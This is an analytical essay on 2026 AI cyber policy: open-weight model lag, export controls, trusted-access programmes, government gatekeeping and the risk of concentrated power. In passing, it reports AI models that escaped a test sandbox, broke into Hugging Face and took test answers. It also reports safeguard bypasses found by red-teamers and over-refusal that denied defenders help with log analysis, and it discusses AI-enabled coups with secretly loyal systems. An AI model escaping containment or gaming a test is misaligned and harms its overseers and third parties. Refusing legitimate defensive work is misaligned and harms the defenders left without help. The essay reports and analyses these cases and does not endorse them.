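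The two kinds of target overlap at first, because a rival still needs a large cluster to train a model with a new capability. Chip controls may therefore lengthen the window a little.

| Policy | Delaying one capability | Preserving a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model's weights | Works until release, or until someone publishes an equal | Works only if developers repeat it with every model |
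| Export controls on chips | Helps early, then weakens as costs fall | Helps while the best models need huge clusters |
| Protecting weights from theft | Helps until someone else builds an equal | Helps against criminals, less against strong states |
| Safeguards on closed models | Helps until an equal open-weight model appears | Developers must renew them with each model |
| Blocking distillation | May add some months | May slow followers |

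Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than the language on either side suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and would use the delay to make society more resilient, though Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. She supports limited delays and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two.

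### A few months, or a year or two

Some critics think nonproliferation can delay the spread of frontier AI by a few months at best. The main training methods are widely known, and companies' job advertisements reveal much of what they plan next. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying, much as more runners broke the four-minute mile after the first did.

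People can also improve a model they already have. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every gain through further training. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so another developer with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same thing even if GLM-5.3 had been banned.

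The same critics point out that many attacks depend on how capable the attacker's model is, regardless of how capable the defenders' models are. A lead helps only if defenders use it to find and repair flaws. This objection applies as much to relying on a standing advantage as to restricting access.

Supporters of longer delays reply that defenders can't adapt quickly. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. This is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't explain how to get it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making release depend on demonstrated safety, judged by common standards. They note that without such standards, one company can publish a model that another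 would consider too dangerous.

Even the critics would use a delay of a few months to prepare. In the earlier example with a six-month window, the browser maker already finishes in time, while the water company needs another 12 months. If the critics are right about how much delay is possible, the delay will help organisations that are nearly ready but do little for the slowest.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

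Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's hacking skills had developed faster than the company expected. It released them on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

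Z.ai delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the company was already selling access to the model through subscriptions that started at $18 a month. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. During the two-week delay, attackers could use GLM-5.3 but couldn't run their own copy without these controls.

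Z.ai also disclosed that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reported that the company offered to scan maintainers' code. The two-week delay set a useful precedent, but it probably added little protection. Two weeks is very little time to repair so many flaws, and even finished Firefox fixes have often taken longer to reach a release. Partners could use the time to test the model's safeguards, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove them.

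The model then spread quickly. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made from it, though one user can account for many downloads. The full model is hard to run. Cornelißen says it needs at least 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle "brutal". But an attacker can rent a server or use the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters to the full model's 753 billion.

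Z.ai released Flash under the permissive MIT licence but chose a different one for the full model. A stricter licence may influence businesses, but it is unlikely to stop criminals. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

### Official tests of Chinese models

Governments can also lengthen the window by giving defenders earlier warning, but only if they test a model before its weights are public. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the findings on 17 July, a month after the model's release.

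British and American officials were faster with Kimi K3, publishing their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading American models. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

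That gave defenders about four days' notice before the planned release. The result was still useful because it suggested Kimi K3 was much less dangerous than its general ability implied. If the result had been more alarming, defenders would have had almost no time to act, and neither agency could order Moonshot AI to keep the weights private.

In a different comparison, described by The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. However, Far.ai found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Getting round a safeguard lets attackers use a frontier capability before any open-weight model has it. The closed model's developer can then repair the safeguard, which can partly reopen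 the lag.

### Learning from a rival's answers

If followers depend on distillation, blocking it would both delay the spread of each capability and help preserve the lead. In April 2026 the White House promised to help American companies detect unauthorised extraction from their models, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

The dispute grew in July, when the administration accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that presidential adviser Michael Kratsios defended distillation as a way to make smaller models, but called covert, industrial-scale copying unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

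Critics doubt that blocking distillation would achieve much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic bars Chinese customers, yet the gap between closed and open models has not grown. However, the gap might have shrunk without those defences, so this doesn't prove that they have little effect.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at exploits. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse most requests for exploits, since their outputs would then contain few examples to learn from. But a developer can teach the skill directly. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments, and in Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

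A government that wants to preserve a lead must also keep putting that lead ahead of other aims. The Entity List, a US trade blacklist, can cut a foreign company off from American chips and software. According to Particle News' *US pauses publication of Entity List*, a summary of Reuters reporting, the Commerce Department held back more than 100 approved additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

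### Open models and the White House framework

In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The review lasts 30 days. During that time, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment and limits its own employees' access.

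The framework excludes open models, and its text rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. Even if it had covered open models, Chinese developers would have had little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3.

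A review that delays only closed models can shorten the head start that most defenders get. Suppose a company is ready to release a closed model on 1 March, and an equal open-weight model is due on 1 September. A 30-day review moves the closed release to 31 March, so ordinary defenders have the model for five months before attackers do, instead of six. If the open-weight developers learn from the public version of the closed model, their release may slip by a month too, keeping the head start at six months. "Trusted partners" may get early access under the framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published who they are.

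*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models. The accord that six American companies signed in September doesn't fill the gap. It is also voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The administration has also considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models, but backed off for now after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Banning the use of these models in the United States would be a poor way to lengthen the lag, because defenders such as hospitals would comply while attackers such as ransomware gangs would download the weights anyway.

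Beijing has more direct power over what Chinese companies publish. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who warn that Beijing's rules may soon change. For now, Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Stanford's Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web.

### What delay costs

Delaying the release of open models withholds them from defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, during a break-in because American models had refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more, which Papadatos calls overstated. One incident can't show how often defenders need an open model, but it does show that access to a closed one is not always a substitute.

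Restricting closed models has a similar drawback. A security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see how skills such as persuasion and finding flaws are developing. He fears that with less access, defenders would have fewer ways to anticipate the next threat.

Companies on both sides of the debate over restricting open models have money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* describes a letter saying that open models strengthen cybersecurity. The security company CrowdStrike signed it, but so did Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, which publish such models. OpenAI later signed a letter against regulating open-weight models. Yet The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which undercut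 their prices.

Keeping the lag open also delays other benefits, such as cheaper products and research that depends on changing a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so nobody can yet say with much confidence how much benefit is lost with each month of delay.

An invented example shows why the purpose of the delay matters. Releasing an open-weight model would bring $200 million a month in benefits, but attackers would use it to do $500 million a month in harm until water companies finish replacing their old computers, which will take a year. During that year, each month of delay is worth a net $300 million. After that, further delay prevents no harm and costs $200 million a month in lost benefits.

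If the water companies need the open model to make their repairs, delaying its release also makes them finish later. If no repair is good enough and safety depends on defenders keeping a lead, the delay can never safely end. The public then loses out again with each new model, and the few companies with the best models keep their privileged position.

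## How a permanent lead can entrench companies and states

When a few organisations always receive the best model first, their competitors, most of the world's governments and nearly all of the public fall behind along with criminals.

### Who gets the newest model

By early June 2026, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations for Project Glasswing, a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of defenders it expected to need such tools. It picked organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if compromised, and required each to meet its security standards. The 150 or so it added in June are based in more than 15 countries.

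OpenAI tried to reach more people by checking identities instead of picking partners one by one. It wrote that deciding centrally who may defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate. Its programme began in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it grew to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Most of them got ordinary models that refused fewer security requests. Those who gave further evidence that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower release.

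Two months later, the US government was helping to decide who got access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that Washington had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, two weeks after blocking the model. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) put their number at more than 100 companies and institutions.

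| Date in 2026 | Model | Who chose the users | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations |
| April | OpenAI models with fewer refusals | OpenAI, through identity checks | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others | About 150 more organisations |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with US approval | Over 100 organisations |
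| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, with US approval | About 20 partners |

### A victim who was not on the list

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with the safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out through an unknown flaw and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database.

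Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East describes how poorly equipped Hugging Face was to respond to the attack. The intruders left more than 17,000 log entries, too many for the security team to read quickly. Hugging Face had access to Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, but the model refused to analyse the logs because they contained attack code. The company didn't qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, later invited Hugging Face into its own programme, and so also decided whether the victim could have better tools.

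Yadav concludes that the people who draw up approved lists can't anticipate who will be attacked next. Hugging Face is a slightly odd example, because so much of the software industry relies on it that they could have guessed it would be a target. But the point holds even for a well-chosen list. Suppose 200 organisations out of 200,000 have priority access, and each is 100 times as likely to be attacked as any of the others. They would still make up only about 9% of the victims, because there are so many other organisations.

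The list might prevent much more than 9% of the damage if its members run the most important systems or write software that everyone uses. A developer could offer everyone else emergency access within hours of an attack. That requires no foresight, but the developer would have to verify that the person asking was the victim and not the intruder.

### How protection turns into power

The argument that a permanent lead is dangerous in itself goes roughly as follows:

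1. A model that helps people defend themselves can also help them attack, spy on or outcompete others.
2. Those who receive it first therefore gain power over those who don't.
3. A standing advantage has no end date, so they regain that power with every new model.
4. The gap meant to contain criminals therefore also weakens rival companies, citizens and smaller states.

The first claim is true of a model but not of everything built with it. For example, customers of the security products that run on Mythos 5 can't ask the model for an attack. The danger comes mainly from those who can use the model directly: its developer, some government agencies and a limited number of partners.

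Early access to a model gives its holder power over others only if they are rivals. A hospital that has Mythos 5 gains no power over the hospital across town, but an intelligence agency that has it gains power over anyone whose computers it wants to enter. That power also depends on the size of the lead. At the pace of progress AISI measured in early 2026, a six-month lead let its holder automate tasks about 2.4 times as long as others could, which is useful but far from enough to dominate them.

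The text of President Trump's June executive order on AI gives the third claim some support. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to new models without defining the term or specifying how long the access lasts. The head start has sometimes been short. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for less than two weeks before the government cleared it for a broad launch. The programme may therefore be permanent while each head start is brief, in which case the harm depends on whether the advantages from successive head starts accumulate.

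As for the fourth claim, people without privileged access have to use public models, as most criminals do, so a lead over criminals is often a lead over the public as well. Public closed models reduce this problem. Yadav describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without the safety filters, so an accountant or a novelist loses very little by using Fable 5, though a security researcher or a newspaper investigating spyware may lose a great deal.

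### Small head starts that add up

Suppose two software companies have 1,000 customers each, and one always gets new models earlier. Each time, it uses the head start to win 2% of its rival's remaining customers. The rival loses 20 customers the first time, and if this happens three times a year for five years, it has about 739 left.

This assumes that customers who leave don't come back when the rival gets the same model. The assumption is fairly realistic for security software, because switching suppliers means connecting a new product to every system and retraining staff. Where switching is easy, the rival would win most of its customers back within weeks, and the gains from each head start would not accumulate.

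A developer is in an even better position than its partners. Anthropic sells Claude Security and also supplies the models inside other companies' security products, so it could give its own product each new model first. It doesn't appear to have done this with Mythos 5, which reached both Claude Security and the other companies' products in August, but those competitors depend on Anthropic continuing to treat them fairly.

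Companies evidently value early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as highly sought after by American companies, although people outside the administration don't know how the programme works. The law firm A&O Shearman, which Just Security cites, advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves for selection. Large companies can do this more easily than small ones. But demand for access doesn't establish that it gives companies a competitive advantage, and Mosk's study of companies with Mythos Preview measured software flaws rather than sales.

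### What a gatekeeper can do

Whoever decides who may use a model can also set conditions and withdraw access later. OpenAI warns that it may restrict the use of its more permissive models by customers who don't let it see how they use them. Monitoring use is a sensible way to catch misuse, but it could also let OpenAI learn about weaknesses in its customers' systems.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. This principle is reasonable, but it favours established companies because new ones have had little time to earn trust.

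Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access because it buys time, but they concede that it divides organisations into AI haves and have-nots. They add that outsiders find it harder to verify a developer's claims about a restricted model. One such claim is that the model is dangerous enough to restrict, so the developer is partly judging whether its own restriction is justified.

Competition between developers limits this power. Suppose three developers each wrongly turn away 20% of legitimate defenders, and their mistakes are independent. Only 8 in every 1,000 defenders would be turned away by all three. If the developers all had to use one government list with the same error rate, that number would be 200. Three separate lists are still much safer than one even though real mistakes are not fully independent, since a volunteer with no employer and poor identity documents may fail every company's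 checks.

### When the government picks the users

There is a good case for involving the government. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers can't see the whole threat because they lack classified intelligence. They accept that the developers' programmes benefit defenders broadly, but think federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators are less involved, and want officials to negotiate access for both. However, a government that can get access for some organisations may also be able to block it for others.

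Trump's order of 2 June describes its review of new models as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

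Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". A report from Amazon about a way round the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions its legal basis. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled exports, but Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025.

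OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request was voluntary in name only. The center often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same conclusion.

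Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Conner objects to using that power in secret, without published rules. Conner says the president could let the Republican National Committee use the newest model before an election and refuse the Democratic one, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's because his family had invested in it. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened.

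Just Security calls such a position a chokepoint, a place in a network that others have to pass through. It suggests that leading developers may welcome the arrangement because they help write the rules and can present themselves as trusted partners while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a chokepoint designed with good intentions becomes a political tool for later administrations, so replacing the current president would not remove the problem.

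It is still unclear how much control the White House has over the lists. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, cites unnamed people who said a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would approve which companies could use new models. A White House official denied this and said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. But in October Anthropic was taking applications from security professionals for its newest models, which suggests developers still choose at least some of the users.

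The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had just asked for its release. They argued that secrecy helps the largest laboratories, because officials had shown the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

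### A government that turns its lead on its own citizens

Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) assesses new models with classified tests, and the government receives the most capable ones 30 days before any trusted partner. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones. An agency with offensive uses for a model may therefore study it a month before the first hospital or water company can use it for defence.

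Governments could use the same abilities at home. Mass surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police, for example, employed about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million. With AI, a government could read messages and write reports using far fewer people, but it doesn't need a lead for that, because an open-weight model can already sort messages. A lead matters more for breaking into well-protected phones, because the better model may find a flaw that the phone's maker has missed.

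*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse or warn others. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters need far fewer people.

Suppose a coup requires 1,000 conspirators, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, the chance that it stays secret is 82%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the need for many conspirators protects a country from a coup.

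Davidson and colleagues identify exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main risks. A head of state or the head of an AI company might be the only person able to use the best systems for planning, cyberattacks or weapons design. They also worry that someone could build AI systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice that loyalty if only a few people could use the systems. The risk grows if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become an enormous lead in capability.

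The access programmes of 2026 do not come close to this. Finding software flaws is not enough to overthrow a government, and hundreds of organisations had some access to Mythos models. Access was most exclusive earlier, when only a developer's own staff and some officials could use a new model, possibly without safeguards. The coup argument is therefore a stronger objection to long periods of secret internal use than to Project Glasswing. Someone who wants defenders to have a standing advantage could accept the argument and ask developers to give defenders access sooner.

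### Countries outside the circle

A government can also exclude whole countries. The June export controls covered every foreign national, including those in allied countries. Glasswing has members abroad, but Yadav notes that Anthropic does not publish the list, that membership is by invitation, and that most developing countries have no way to join. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to respond to an attack with whatever tools are public.

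OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to allied democracies over time, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. This would help some countries, but they would still depend on decisions by the US government and American AI companies. A state might hesitate to criticise American policy if its banks needed American permission for their defences.

Yadav recommends that most countries build their cyber defence on open models. These would be some months behind the frontier, and the strongest would come from China, whose government could stop companies from publishing more. But nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded. A small state may be better off with a somewhat weaker model it can rely on than a better one it could suddenly lose access to.

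### Whether wider release would be safer

Releasing every model to everyone at once would end priority access, but it could give attackers more power than it takes from companies and governments. For example, giving a ransomware gang the same ability as the state to close a town's hospital would not make the town's residents freer. This argument against simultaneous release is strongest in biology, where a single attacker might kill a very large number of people. It is weaker for abilities that are mainly useful in business, since restricting those protects incumbents without preventing attacks.

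A temporary window also concentrates access. When Glasswing began, about 50 partner organisations had Mythos Preview and the public did not. If the window is temporary, these partners lose their privileged access once the capability spreads. But if each new capability opens another window for the same partners, they end up with a standing advantage.

Competing developers limit one another, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview, but they limit the government much less. Conner writes that the administration punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract for classified work, and that OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. When one developer sets conditions, a government can turn to a rival that asks for fewer, so the same competition that protects customers from a single company's refusal also makes it harder for companies to refuse the state.

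Open-weight models may be the best existing check on this entrenchment. As long as they stay three to seven months behind the frontier, no excluded company or country has to fall much further behind than that. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the government's review would exempt such models, so this check remains in place for now.

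Open models are a better check on slow abuses than on fast ones. A company that overcharges its customers for years will lose them once a free model is good enough, but a coup might succeed in days. The check also weakens as the standing advantage grows. If defenders need a 12-month lead to stop criminals, ordinary people who rely on open models must be 12 months behind too, unless the defenders' programme admits them.

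### Rules for whoever holds the lead

The most direct remedy is to give more people access to frontier AI. A developer or government could publish its criteria for access, admit anyone who meets them, and give reasons and a right of appeal to anyone it turns away. OpenAI has moved toward this by using identity checks and objective criteria, while the White House has moved away from it with a framework it has not published.

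Broad access increases the risk that attackers will get access too. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an attacker takes over its account. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 18%. With 200,000, there would be about 200 takeovers a year. But an attacker who takes over an account still doesn't have the model's weights, and the developer can notice the misuse and close the account. Broad access is therefore much easier to justify when the model stays on the developer's computers than when partners receive copies of it.

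Expiry dates could stop restrictions from outlasting their purpose. Developers could promise to lift the limits on a model's dangerous skills once an open-weight model has the same skills, since there would be little left to contain. Under this rule, the limits on Mythos Preview would have ended by November 2026. The rule would shorten each head start, but the same partners could still get the next model first.

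A government could instead make the whole programme lapse unless the legislature renews it, but history suggests that renewal becomes routine. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records in secret, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and it lapsed only in 2020. Legislators would find an access programme even harder to end if they believed that defenders could not cope without it. An expiry date therefore suits a programme meant for a one-time window, but if the programme gives defenders a standing advantage, the date mostly ensures that legislators debate it regularly.

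Outside auditors could compare accepted and rejected applicants and check whether a developer's partners or political allies received special treatment. They would also need to examine what the developer and the government do with models before anyone else has them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about their models' capabilities and how they use their computing power, test models for secret loyalties, and build security controls that even senior executives can't bypass. These audits would be intrusive, and auditors of military uses would need security clearances from the government they were checking.

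Conner wants Congress to pass a law that requires disclosure whenever a president restricts a model, lets the developer challenge the decision in court, and possibly lets Congress overturn it. These would be real limits on pressure from the White House. The Frontier Act, which Conner calls an early attempt to address some of the issues, was still a bill in early December.

Another remedy is to give the best models to people whose job is to oppose or supervise the government. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to share access, and want legislatures to build their own technical expertise. A congressional committee could then use the same model as the NSA to examine how an agency's software treats citizens, and both main parties could start using it to secure their campaigns on the same day. But the committee would still need records of what the agency is doing, and officials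 could refuse to hand them over. The remedy is hardly available in a country without independent courts or a real opposition.

All these rules try to restrain whoever holds the lead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to make the lead matter less. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that protect people, without first deciding who deserves protection. Examples include clean indoor air, secure software and encryption. Switzerland's mountains are similar, since they help residents resist an invader but are of little use for invading anyone else.

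Buterin also worried about monopoly. In each of nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to letting a single group control it. His followers are not a representative sample, but the polls suggest that some supporters of technology fear concentrated power more than they fear delay.

Defensive acceleration fits well with lasting hardening. A patched phone resists criminals, foreign spies and its owner's own government, and still does if the owner loses access to the newest AI model. However, patching also protects criminals' phones, and strong defences can help a dictator stay in power. Some tools don't fit the idea because they are useful to both attackers and defenders, such as a model that searches for software flaws, so someone still has to decide who gets access to them.

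Governments also have mixed incentives to pay for protections that everyone can keep, because an agency that breaks into phones loses some of that ability whenever someone makes phones more secure.
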